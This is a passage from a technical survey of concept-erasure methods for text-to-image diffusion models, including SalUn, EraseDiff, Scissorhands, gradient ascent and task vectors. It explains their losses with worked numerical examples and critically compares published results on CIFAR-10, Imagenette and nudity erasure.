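Because both predictions come from the model being trained, the forgetting term is also zero if the "garbage truck" prediction rises to 0.30. This outcome is unwanted because the model would then turn a noised church into a church under either prompt. The retain term discourages it indirectly by training the model to draw garbage trucks from noised garbage trucks. An implementation can rule it out by treating the prediction under $c'$ as a fixed target.

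Even with a fixed target, the loss probably has little effect at low noise levels. Once a latent shows most of a church, the original model can infer most of the noise from the picture, so its predictions under the two prompts should be close. The forgetting term is then small before training starts, even though both predictions lead to a finished church. SalUn does train on latents that show a spire, whereas Selective Amnesia's substitute images never show one. But SalUn's target for those latents is the original model's prediction under the prompt "garbage truck", which may well lead to a finished church too.

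### Forgetting a class

Fan and colleagues first tested SalUn on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, which takes a class name instead of a written prompt. They erased airplanes with 1,000 training updates, compared with 80,000 for retraining from scratch. They measured success by unlearning accuracy, the share of images generated for the erased class that a separate classifier does not assign to that class.

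| CIFAR-10, airplane erased | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without airplanes | 100% | 11.69 |
| ESD | 100% | 17.37 |
| SalUn | 100% | 11.21 |

SalUn matched retraining on both measures. ESD's perfect score may partly reflect poor images, because a classifier won't recognise an airplane in a badly drawn picture. The paper's text reports that SalUn's unlearning accuracy was 0.84 points lower than ESD's, but its table doesn't show this gap.

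The larger test used Stable Diffusion and the ten classes of Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection. For each class, Fan and colleagues trained one model with SalUn, one with ESD and one with Forget-Me-Not, another concept-erasure method. They prompted the models with "an image of" the class and scored the results with ResNet-50. They computed FID on the classes each model was supposed to keep. They cite Selective Amnesia but did not compare it with the other methods in this test.

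| Erased class | Unlearning accuracy: SalUn | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | FID: SalUn | ESD | Forget-Me-Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 99.6% | 98.6% | 23.8% | 0.90 | 1.91 | 1.32 |
| Tench | 100.0% | 99.4% | 42.4% | 2.53 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Cassette player | 99.8% | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.91 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| Golf ball | 98.8% | 99.6% | 15.4% | 1.45 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Average of ten classes | 99.82% | 99.40% | 42.54% | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.30 |

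Even the original model would score above zero on this measure. In the ESD experiments, ResNet-50 recognised 73.8% of its churches, which gives an unlearning accuracy of 26.2%. Compared with that baseline, Forget-Me-Not had no visible effect on churches. Its 93.8% for cassette players is also unimpressive, since ResNet-50 seldom recognises even the original model's cassette players.

SalUn's lead over ESD is small, at one percentage point on churches. ESD's own score on that class differs by about 53 points between papers. After Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase churches, ResNet-50 still detected them in 54.2% of images, compared with only 1.4% in the SalUn paper. Differences in how the two groups ran ESD clearly matter more than the gap in this table. As in the UCE experiments, the test prompts also name the erased class.

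### Nudity

To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 800 images from one prompt for a nude person and 800 from one prompt for a clothed person. They used the nude images as the forget set and computed the mask from them. The clothed images were the retain set, and their prompt was also the $c'$ in the forgetting term. They then generated images from I2P, the benchmark that Gandikota and colleagues had used, and counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector.

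SalUn produced fewer detections than ESD, Forget-Me-Not and the unedited model in every category. These counts appear only in a chart. The paper's abstract gives an unlearning accuracy of "nearly 100%" for harmful images, but that figure matches the results on Imagenette, which contains fish, churches and other harmless objects.

Since many I2P prompts don't name nudity, this experiment offers some evidence that SalUn's edit reaches beyond its training prompt. But SalUn's retain set contained only clothed people, so the model may simply have become more likely to put clothes on anyone it draws. Comparing pictures of swimmers, for example, before and after the edit would help distinguish a narrow erasure of nudity from a general shift toward clothing.

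### How much the mask contributes

Most of the evidence for SalUn's saliency mask comes from classifiers. Fan and colleagues added the mask to four existing unlearning techniques and used each to make a classifier forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images. They compared the results with a retrained model by measuring accuracy on the forgotten images, the remaining training images and new images, as well as the outcome of a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training set.

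| Technique | Average gap from retraining, no mask | With SalUn's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 3.78 | 2.37 |
| Influence unlearning | 4.06 | 3.57 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 | 4.06 |

Only random labelling improves greatly, and nearly all of that improvement is on the membership attack, where the gap falls from 24.48 to 1.51. The gap in accuracy on the forgotten images barely changes, from 2.37 to 2.39. The masked version also had an extra setting to tune, since Fan and colleagues searched over the share of weights to freeze as well as the learning rate.

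For generators, SalUn compares its mask with a random one in the CIFAR-10 model. With the random mask, the model sometimes produced noise when the requested class was "airplane", and its images of several classes it should have kept got worse. This comparison is based on sample images.

They also varied the share of frozen weights from 10% to 90%. With 10% frozen, the model stopped drawing airplanes but its other pictures got worse, and with 90% frozen, it still drew airplanes. Freezing half was a reasonable compromise, though in classifiers the best share rose with the amount of data to forget. A softer version, which penalises the total size of the weight changes instead of freezing weights, did no better.

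Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested the mask under tighter controls. They erased one class at a time from a CIFAR-10 classifier by random labelling and changed only the mask between runs, keeping the loss, learning rate and amount of training fixed. Every version stopped predicting the erased class. They then averaged the network's internal features over five pictures of the erased class and checked how many other pictures of that class lay closest to this average.

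| Classifier | Erased class recovered from internal features |
|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% |
| Random mask of the same size | 93.9% |
| No mask | 93.6% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% |

The mask made no practical difference, and the class remained far easier to recover than in a retrained model. The masks were also not very specific to the class. Two random masks that each select half the weights overlap by about 0.33, measured as the weights they share divided by the weights in either mask. Masks for different classes overlapped by 0.397, and a mask for the erased class overlapped by 0.395 with one computed on the retain set. Squared gradients selected largely the same weights as SalUn, so the cancellation that separates SalUn's score from Fisher information mattered little here.

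These results don't contradict the random-mask pictures from the CIFAR-10 generator. Habbati and colleagues studied classifiers, in which about 92% of the squared gradient fell in the last part of the network, and gradients may be distributed differently in a U-Net. A mask could also protect the quality of other images without erasing the concept any more deeply. But the experiment makes it harder to believe that SalUn's mask finds the particular weights that encode churches.

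Other work suggests that the median threshold is not the best choice even for SalUn's purpose. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) compares several gradient-based masks and reports that its own variants improve the forgetting measures but moderately worsen accuracy and FID. It also finds that computing SalUn's mask makes some unlearning methods about 55% slower, whereas Fan and colleagues measured almost no extra time for random labelling, an increase from 2.64 to 2.66 minutes.

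### Which layers can change

SalUn's mask covers the whole denoiser, a U-Net, so it can select weights in the convolutions and self-attention layers, which don't take text input, as well as in cross-attention. SalUn doesn't change the text encoder or the image decoder. A public collection of converted models, *SalUn Stable Diffusion v1.4 checkpoints*, contains only U-Net weights and uses the original Stable Diffusion for everything else.

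Later papers disagree about whether this breadth is useful. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) restricts its mask to cross-attention, on the view that those layers hold most of the information about the concept. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) edits cross-attention and then also shrinks selected directions in the self-attention weights, because patterns specific to the concept remain there after the first edit and can still be exploited. If the second paper is right, a mask confined to cross-attention would lose SalUn's main advantage when someone avoids the erased word.

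This choice also affects how to interpret a published result for "SalUn". The *Train Config* settings page of a later reimplementation lets the user train the full network, self-attention only, cross-attention only, or everything except cross-attention. The default is cross-attention only.

### How the edit could reach the empty prompt

SalUn's forgetting term does not include the unconditional prediction. If a network's prediction were just the sum of a shared part and a prompt-specific part, the shared part would cancel out of the difference between the two predictions the term compares, and training on that difference could never change the model's output for an empty prompt.

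Real denoisers don't separate the two so neatly. Suppose the prediction is $s(1+p)$, where $s$ is a shared weight of 0.20 and $p$ depends on the prompt: 0.5 for "church", −0.4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for an empty prompt. These values give the same predictions as before, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.20. The forgetting term becomes

$$s^2(0.5+0.4)^2 = 0.0324$$

Training can reduce the term by bringing the two values of $p$ together, which leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.20, or by shrinking $s$. If $s$ falls to 0.15, the term falls to about 0.018 and the unconditional prediction to 0.15. The model then behaves differently on a noised church even when the prompt doesn't mention churches, which is how SalUn could resist a well-chosen starting latent better than an edit to the word alone.

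The retain term works against this route, because the model also uses $s$ for the prompts it should keep. But SalUn has no elastic penalty on the weights its mask allows to change, so the edit can spread further than it can in Selective Amnesia.

Fine-tuning often does change unconditional predictions. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that they deteriorate badly in several models fine-tuned for new tasks, such as editing a picture from written instructions. Replacing them with the base model's unconditional predictions improved the images. Those models were trained differently from SalUn's, and their unconditional predictions got worse in general. Such damage might make a church harder to recover from an empty prompt, but it would also make a barn harder to draw.

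## EraseDiff and Scissorhands: handling the conflict between forgetting and retaining

A denoiser uses many of the same weights to draw a church and a barn, so training it to forget churches often makes its barns worse. Selective Amnesia and SalUn add a forgetting term to a retain term and follow the gradient of the sum. When the two terms conflict, a fixed weighting can let either one dominate. Two methods from Monash University instead measure the conflict at each training step and adjust the update. *EraseDiff* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) trains the denoiser to give a wrong answer on the concept's images while keeping each update as close as possible to the one computed from the retain set. *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) resets the weights that matter most for the concept's images and then repairs the damage to everything else.

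### Two gradients in conflict

The gradient of a loss points in the direction of fastest increase, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, because a small gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other.

In a toy denoiser with only two weights, the retain loss has gradient $r = (1, 0)$ and the forgetting loss has gradient $u = (-2, 2)$, so $r\cdot u = -2$. If the weights move by $-\zeta d$ for a small $\zeta$, the retain loss falls by about $\zeta\,r\cdot d$ and the forgetting loss by about $\zeta\,u\cdot d$. The table leaves out the factor $\zeta$, and a negative number means the loss rises.

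| Update | Direction $d$ | Fall in retain loss | Fall in forgetting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain gradient alone | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 |
| Plain sum of the gradients | (−1, 2) | −1 | 6 |
| EraseDiff, with a required rate of 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Scissorhands, repair stage | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Minimizing the plain sum of the forgetting and retaining losses erases the concept quickly but damages the retained images. EraseDiff requires the forgetting loss to fall at a set rate and takes the update direction closest to the retain gradient that meets this requirement. Scissorhands does much the same with a required rate of zero, so its repair can't undo the forgetting but doesn't have to add to it. Subtracting the conflicting part of a gradient in this way is called gradient projection.

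These figures hold only for very small steps, and in practice they describe the current batch of images, so a step that preserves the model's performance on one batch of barn images may still worsen it on the next.

### A wrong target for the noise

EraseDiff's forgetting loss resembles the ordinary denoising loss with a different target:

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0\in D_f,\,t,\,\epsilon,\,\epsilon_f}\,\|\epsilon_f - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\|^2$$

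The latent $z_t$ is a church image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ added as usual, but the denoiser has to predict $\epsilon_f$, which comes from a different distribution and is unrelated to the noise in the latent. In the first version of the paper, each entry of $\epsilon_f$ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

No network can predict a random number that is independent of its input, so the squared error is lowest when the denoiser outputs the average of the possible targets, which is 0.5 for every entry. Training therefore pushes the denoiser towards 0.5 everywhere when it receives a noised church with the prompt "church". If the sampler subtracts the same constant everywhere, the real noise stays in the latent, and the resulting picture should be unrecognisable. Guidance amplifies the error. With the unconditional prediction of 0.20 from the earlier examples, a guidance scale of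 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 2.45.

Unlike gradient ascent on the denoising error, this loss has a minimum, so training can finish. The drawback is that prompts naming the concept produce static, as they do when random noise is the substitute image. A variant in the later version's supplement replaces $\epsilon_f$ with the model's own prediction under a substitute prompt, much as SalUn does.

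### From a nested problem to a single step

The first version, from January 2024, poses erasure as two nested problems. The inner problem minimises the forgetting loss, and the outer problem looks for weights that solve the inner one while keeping the retain loss $L_r$ as low as possible. Solving the inner problem completely at every step would take too long, so EraseDiff copies the current weights $\theta$ and takes $K$ gradient steps on the forgetting loss to reach $\phi^K$. The difference

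$$g(\theta) = L_f(\theta) - L_f(\phi^K)$$

estimates how much forgetting is still available nearby. When $g$ reaches zero, $K$ more steps would achieve nothing. EraseDiff then updates the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \zeta\,[\nabla L_r(\theta) + \lambda\nabla g(\theta)]$$

Only first derivatives appear here, whereas most methods for nested problems need expensive second derivatives.

The first version sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 by default and mentions automatic weighting as an alternative. The latest version, from November 2024, builds the weighting into the method by choosing the update direction $\delta$ as the solution to a constrained problem:

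$$\min_\delta \tfrac12\|\nabla L_r - \delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla g\cdot\delta \ge a_t$$

The number $a_t$ is the required rate of forgetting at step $t$. The solution is $\delta = \nabla L_r + \lambda_t\nabla g$, with

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right\}$$

In the two-weight example, with $\nabla g = u$ and $a_t = 2$, $\lambda_t$ is (2 + 2)/8 = 0.5 and the direction is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−2, 2) = (0, 1), as in the table. If the retain gradient already lowers the forgetting loss fast enough, $\lambda_t$ is zero and EraseDiff follows the retain gradient alone.

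The inner loop may contribute less than one would expect from the nested formulation. If the software treats $L_f(\phi^K)$ as a constant when it differentiates $g$, then $\nabla g$ equals $\nabla L_f$. The $K$ extra steps then affect the update only if $a_t$ depends on the size of $g$, and with a fixed $\lambda$ they have no effect.

Wu and colleagues also prove that any point the algorithm converges to is Pareto optimal, meaning no change could improve one of the two losses without worsening the other. The proof assumes that the inner loop reaches a minimum of the forgetting loss, but in practice the loop stops after $K$ steps. Pareto optimality is also a weak guarantee by itself, because if the original model were the unique minimum of the retain loss, it would be Pareto optimal without having forgotten anything.

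### Results on small images

The first version contains no text-to-image experiments. Its main test erases birds and ships from a class-labelled CIFAR-10 model. Wu and colleagues generated 5,000 images per class and used a separate classifier to count how many of those for the erased classes still looked like birds or ships. The last column averages their FID scores for the other eight classes.

| | Recognised as bird or ship | Average FID, other classes |
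|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 15.3 |
| Retrained without birds and ships | 1.4% | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 70.0% | 18.6 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 43.6% | 306.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.3% | 26.7 |

EraseDiff offers a much better compromise than the two simple alternatives and takes about 10 minutes, compared with roughly 27 hours for retraining. But unlike retraining, it makes images of the other classes noticeably worse. The damage is greater when the retain set consists of generated images, with FID on the other classes averaging 32.8.

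Some of the paper's other measures are weak evidence of forgetting. Wu and colleagues count a high FID on the erased classes as success, and for birds it rises from 19.6 to 256.3. The retrained model scores only 152.4, because it draws other objects when given the label for birds. A score above the retrained model's mostly shows that the images have become less realistic. Wu and colleagues also measure how far each model's weights are from the retrained model's. EraseDiff's distance is 1.3534, but the gradient-ascent model, which can no longer draw anything, has the smallest distance at 1.3533.

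One baseline tests whether forgetting and retaining need such careful handling. It subtracts a multiple of the denoising loss on the forget set from the retain loss and minimises the result. With a multiple of 0.3 it barely forgets, and with 0.5 the average FID on the other classes rises to 52.9. However, this baseline raises the ordinary denoising error instead of using EraseDiff's altered target, so EraseDiff's advantage could come from the target as much as from the way it combines the gradients.

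The other baseline first uses gradient ascent to remove the erased classes, which also ruins all the others, and then trains on the retain set alone. After 100 epochs of this training, the other classes have mostly recovered, with an average FID of 19.7. Birds, an erased class, have mostly recovered too, with their FID falling from 292.4 to 30.9, even though the retain set has no images of them. The model evidently still held the information needed to draw birds in some form, and ordinary training on other classes, such as cats and trucks, brought it back.

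### EraseDiff in Stable Diffusion

The later version, published as *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2025), adds experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wu and colleagues compare EraseDiff with their own runs of SalUn on each Imagenette class, using the same two measures as the SalUn paper.

| Erased class | Unlearning accuracy: SalUn | EraseDiff | FID: SalUn | EraseDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
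| Church | 100% | 100% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Tench | 100% | 100% | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| French horn | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| Golf ball | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| Average of ten classes | 99.88% | 99.91% | 1.29 | 1.11 |

Both methods score near the maximum on this test, so a gap of 0.03 points is too small to show which one erases more. EraseDiff has the lower FID for seven of the ten classes, which is some evidence that it preserves other images better.

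EraseDiff gets a perfect unlearning accuracy score on tench because the classifier never labels its output as a tench. Yet Wu and colleagues acknowledge that images can keep features resembling the forgotten class, and they give tench as an example. Unlearning accuracy depends only on the classifier's top label, so an image with the fish's colouring but a different label counts as fully forgotten. The remaining features could still help someone recover the concept.

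For nudity, the forget set has about 400 images generated from four nudity-related words, and the retain set has about 400 generated from "a person wearing clothes". On 1,000 images generated from explicit prompts, a detector finds fewer body parts in EraseDiff's outputs than in those of ESD or Selective Amnesia. Wu and colleagues inspected the images that the detector still flagged and report that none showed explicit nudity.

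The EraseDiff variant with a substitute prompt gives a more useful comparison of damage. After this erasure it has an FID of 19.55 and a CLIP score of 30.31, while Wu and Harandi report 25.06 and 28.91 for SalUn in the same kind of test. Because the two methods use similar targets here, the gap suggests that EraseDiff's handling of the conflict helps preserve other images, though the methods also differ in which weights they train.

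### The label decides where EraseDiff acts

In the Stable Diffusion experiments, each forget image is paired with its own label. A church image is paired with the prompt "an image of church", and the nudity images are paired with the four words used to generate them. The forgetting loss therefore gives the denoiser a wrong target only when the concept's prompt is present. Like SalUn's loss, it does not constrain the unconditional prediction on the same noised church image.

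According to the supplement, EraseDiff trains only the "unconditional (non-cross-attention) layers" when it erases nudity. Despite the name, the prompt still affects these layers, because the loss trains them under a prompt that names the concept and cross-attention passes the prompt's influence on to them. As with ESD-u, training these layers makes the erasure more likely to change what the model generates from an empty prompt, though this may not happen.

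Erasure without prompts would need no new formula, because Wu and colleagues define their loss so that the prompt can be empty. The first version of their paper applies it to face generators that take no prompt or label. One experiment removes blond hair from a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. FID rises from 8.95 to 10.70, compared with 12.35 and 17.21 for two settings of the baseline that subtracts the forget-set loss. In sample images, the edited model produces people without blond hair, much as a retrained model does. Some pictures from other unconditional models become unrecognisable. The paper does not report how often blond hair still appears, and nobody supplied these models with a chosen starting latent.

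The conflict is much harder to avoid without a prompt. At high noise levels, a blond face and a dark-haired face are nearly indistinguishable, yet the denoiser has to predict 0.5 for one and the true noise for the other. If the true noise in some entry is 1.0 and the two kinds of face count equally, the best single prediction is 0.75, which is wrong for both. With a prompt, the denoiser can predict 0.5 for "church" and 1.0 for "barn", even if the noised images look identical. An update that reconciles forgetting with retaining is therefore likely to rely on the prompt, and a method that protects retained images more carefully may make erasure depend more on the concept's name.

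### Finding the weights to reset

Scissorhands handles the conflict in two stages, trimming and repair. Trimming finds the weights that matter most for the forget set and replaces them with random values.

The score it uses, connection sensitivity, comes from network pruning, which removes unneeded weights to make a network smaller. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to know how much the loss would change if they deleted a single weight. Testing each one separately would take a pass through the data for every weight in the network. Instead they imagine a switch $s_j$ that multiplies weight $j$ and equals 1 when the connection is on. By the chain rule, the effect of turning the switch down slightly depends on

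$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial s_j}\bigg|_{s_j=1} = \theta_j\,\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_j}$$

Ordinary training software computes this product for all the weights at once. Lee and colleagues take its absolute value, divide that by the total over all weights, and keep the connections with the highest scores. Scissorhands averages the product over the forget set and resets the highest-scoring weights.

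The score can rank weights differently from the plain gradient that SalUn's mask uses. In the five-weight example for SalUn, weight 2 has a value of −0.20 and a gradient of −0.30, so its sensitivity is 0.060. Weight 3 has a value of 0.80 and a gradient of only 0.07, so its sensitivity is 0.056. The two sensitivities are almost equal, although the gradients differ by a factor of about four.

Wu and Harandi print the score without the absolute value, though they presumably intend it, as in SNIP. The omission would matter if they ranked weights by the signed score. A positive score means that shrinking the weight lowers the loss on the forget set, so resetting only the weights with large positive scores would remove those that hindered the model from drawing the concept.

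A more basic problem is that SNIP scores a network before training, while Scissorhands scores one that already fits the data. Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero even for important weights. For example, if the loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and training has brought the weight $\theta$ to 1, the gradient and the sensitivity are both 0, but setting the weight to 0 would raise the loss by 0.5. The sensitivity score is inaccurate here because it approximates the effect of small changes, and resetting a weight is a large change.

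In the classification experiments, Scissorhands apparently resets at most about a tenth of the weights, since Wu and Harandi use settings from 0.9 to just under 1 and note that higher settings reset fewer weights. They also find that trimming works with only part of the forget set. For a large forget set from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, about 3% of the images was enough.

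### Repair without relearning

The reset also damages what the model should keep. Training on the retain set alone would repair it but could bring the concept back, as EraseDiff's two-stage baseline did with birds. Scissorhands therefore minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_r(\theta) - \lambda L_D(\theta)$$

where $L_D$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set. The minus sign rewards a higher error on the concept's images. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the whole objective and $g_f$ the gradient of $L_D$. If $g_o\cdot g_f$ is positive, the next step would make the model better at the concept, so Scissorhands looks for the closest direction that doesn't:

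$$\min_g \tfrac12\|g-g_o\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_f\cdot g \le 0$$

The solution is $g = g_o - v\,g_f$, with $v = \max\{0,\; g_o\cdot g_f/\|g_f\|^2\}$. The original problem has one unknown for each network weight, but this form leaves only the number $v$ to find. The paper prints the problem of finding $v$ as a maximisation, but the expression has no maximum, and minimising it gives the right $v$.

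In the two-weight example, raising $L_D$ means lowering the forgetting loss, so $g_f = -u = (2, -2)$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the combined gradient is (1, 0) − 0.05 × (2, −2) = (0.9, 0.1). Its inner product with $g_f$ is 1.6, which gives $v$ = 1.6/8 = 0.2 and a final direction of (0.5, 0.5).

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.2 gives the same final direction, because the $\lambda$ term only adds a multiple of $g_f$ and the projection removes everything along $g_f$. So $\lambda$ affects whether the projection applies, but has no other influence on steps where it does. When the objective already increases the error on the concept, Scissorhands leaves the step unchanged and $\lambda$ has its full effect. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on retained and new images was highest at $\lambda = 0.05$, and larger values lowered accuracy on the forget set.

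### Evidence from classifiers

Most experiments in *Scissorhands* test whether image classifiers can forget a random share of their training images. Each classifier's score is its average gap from a retrained model across four measures, as in the SalUn paper.

| | SalUn | Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forgetting 10% | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, forgetting 50% | 2.18 | 3.29 |
| CIFAR-100, forgetting 10% | 10.45 | 4.11 |
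| CIFAR-100, forgetting 50% | 8.54 | 15.08 |
| SVHN, forgetting 10% | 3.99 | 1.43 |
| SVHN, forgetting 50% | 2.66 | 3.21 |

Scissorhands comes closer to retraining when the forget set is small, and SalUn comes closer when it is large. For the task in the top row, however, Fan and colleagues reported a gap of 1.15 for SalUn, which is smaller than the gap for Scissorhands. Scissorhands' lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore smaller than the difference between two groups' runs of SalUn.

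Forgetting random images is also a different task from erasing a concept. A classifier retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 still labels 94.8% of those images correctly, since it was trained on many similar ones. Removing identities from a face-recognition model is closer to concept erasure. When Wu and Harandi removed half of 307 identities, the model still recognised 54.9% of the forgotten faces after SalUn, compared with 0.8% after Scissorhands. When they removed only 10% of the identities, the model recognised almost none of the forgotten faces after either method.

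The ablations, which forget 10% of CIFAR-10, separate the parts of the method:

| | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on new images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 94.8% | 94.3% | – |
| Scissorhands, uniform random reset | 95.4% | 92.9% | 1.62 |
| Without projection | 98.1% | 93.1% | 2.92 |
| Gaussian random reset | 94.7% | 92.1% | 1.80 |
| Reset to 0 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 1.96 |
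| Reset to 1 | 84.3% | 83.4% | 10.46 |

Without projection, the repair restores much of the accuracy on the forgotten images, which supports the reason for using projection. How the reset chooses its random values matters little, except that setting every weight to 1 harms the whole classifier. The table does not include a version that resets randomly chosen weights, which would show whether connection sensitivity finds weights specific to the forget set or whether damaging any tenth of the network would be enough. The tests of SalUn's mask by Habbati and colleagues make this question more important.

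Wu and Harandi also fine-tuned the edited classifiers on the forget set until they regained their old accuracy. SalUn's models needed about 24 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 42 on CIFAR-100, while Scissorhands' models needed more than 200 on both. This is consistent with Wu and Harandi's earlier argument that SalUn's wrong labels might let a network memorise the images it should forget. But without the same figure for a retrained model, it is hard to know whether Scissorhands' models took so long because they had lost the knowledge or because they had become difficult to train. Scissorhands is also slower than SalUn, taking 18% of the time needed for retraining compared with 7.5%.

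### Scissorhands in Stable Diffusion

The Stable Diffusion experiments are much less extensive. To erase nudity, Wu and Harandi used two sets of about 400 images, generated from the same prompts as in EraseDiff. When the prompts named the concept, the detector found no exposed sensitive content in images from either Scissorhands or SalUn. On the broader benchmark, SalUn did better than Scissorhands in the most sensitive categories, but the detector made many mistakes. In one category, seven of the nine Scissorhands images it flagged were false alarms. Wu and Harandi list incomplete erasure among their method's limitations.

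After this erasure, Scissorhands scored an FID of 19.45 and a CLIP score of 30.73 on COCO captions, both better than SalUn's. Scissorhands also reports an unlearning accuracy of 100% and an FID of 1.09 on Imagenette, against 100% and 1.49 for SalUn. SalUn's two Imagenette figures match those in the tench row of the EraseDiff comparison, so the Imagenette result probably covers only that class.

The appendix lists the prompts that generated the forget and retain images, but not which prompt accompanies each image in training. Each image is probably paired with the prompt that generated it, since the method computes its loss on pairs of images and labels, and in a text-to-image model the prompt serves as the label.

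If so, the trimming stage still has an effect that the losses of EraseDiff and SalUn don't guarantee. The prompt influences which weights score highly, but a weight reset to a random value has that value for every prompt, including an empty one. If the reset reaches convolutions and self-attention, it could weaken the model's ability to draw a church from a noised church without text.

The repair can undo this without violating its constraint. The projection uses $g_f$ computed under the concept's prompt, so it prevents the model from getting better at churches only when the prompt says "church". Suppose the denoising error on churches under an empty prompt has the gradient (2, −1), which points in nearly the same direction as $g_f$ = (2, −2). The repair direction (0.5, 0.5) has an inner product of 0 with $g_f$ but 0.5 with the empty-prompt gradient, so each step leaves the prompted error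 unchanged and makes the model better at churches without a prompt. EraseDiff's direction, (0, 1), has an inner product of −1 with the empty-prompt gradient, so it happens to make the model worse at churches without a prompt.

Other gradients would reverse these outcomes, because neither method's constraint includes the empty prompt. Adding a second constraint to Scissorhands' projection, on the unconditional error, would fix this but leave the repair fewer directions in which to move.

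## Lowering the probability of concept images: gradient ascent, task vectors and preference training

Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff give the denoiser a target to predict in response to the concept's prompt. A blunter approach sets no target and instead makes the model worse at denoising pictures of the concept, so it becomes less likely to produce them. Gradient ascent does this by raising the ordinary training loss on those pictures. The task-vector method fine-tunes the model on the concept, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Preference training pairs each picture of the concept with a matching one without it, which indicates what part of the scene to remove.

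### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the denoising loss on the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{z_0\in D_f,\,t,\,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_f)\|^2$$

A squared error has no upper limit, so this loss has no minimum. The error also grows faster with each step, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. Suppose a single weight sets one entry of the prediction, the entry is off by 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is 0.2, so one step raises the error to 0.12, and each later step multiplies it by 1.2 again. The error is about 0.6 after 10 steps and about 5,600 after 60. Learning rates in practice are far smaller, but the loss still has no minimum where training could settle once the model has forgotten churches.

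Someone therefore has to choose when to stop. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, stopped very early because longer gradient ascent is known to degrade the whole model, as it did in the EraseDiff experiments. They erased ten object classes and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 generated images of each concept, paired with their prompts. Most concepts got 60 training steps, but English springers and garbage trucks got only 10. If each step is one weight update on 20 images, the garbage truck run used less than half of its forget set.

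### Task vectors

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. To erase churches, one first trains the original model $\theta^*$ on pictures of churches with the ordinary denoising loss, which gives new weights $\theta_c$. One then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau = \theta_c - \theta^*, \qquad \theta = \theta^* - \alpha\tau$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If two weights start at (0.50, −0.20) and fine-tuning moves them to (0.54, −0.30), the task vector is (0.04, −0.10). With $\alpha = 1.75$, the value Lu and colleagues used, subtracting $\alpha$ times the task vector from the starting weights gives (0.50 − 0.07, −0.20 + 0.175) = (0.43, −0.025). Pham, Marshall and colleagues had earlier proposed using task vectors for concept erasure.

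Task vectors are closely related to gradient ascent. If fine-tuning takes a single step with learning rate $\zeta$, the task vector is $\tau = -\zeta\nabla\ell$, where $\ell$ is the denoising loss on the concept. Subtracting $\alpha\tau$ then moves the weights by $+\alpha\zeta\nabla\ell$, which is one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods differ, because gradient ascent keeps computing gradients on a model that it is damaging, while fine-tuning lowers a loss that has a minimum. The strength $\alpha$ can also be changed without retraining. However, subtracting the task vector is an extrapolation. A small subtraction raises the loss on churches, but there is no guarantee of how a large $\alpha$ affects churches or anything else.

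Lu and colleagues compared both methods with text-keyed methods and with STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them. The table gives the share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the object, first for prompts naming the erased concept, then for a learned embedding of it, and finally for concepts that should have been preserved.

| | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, learned embedding | Unrelated concepts |
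|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |

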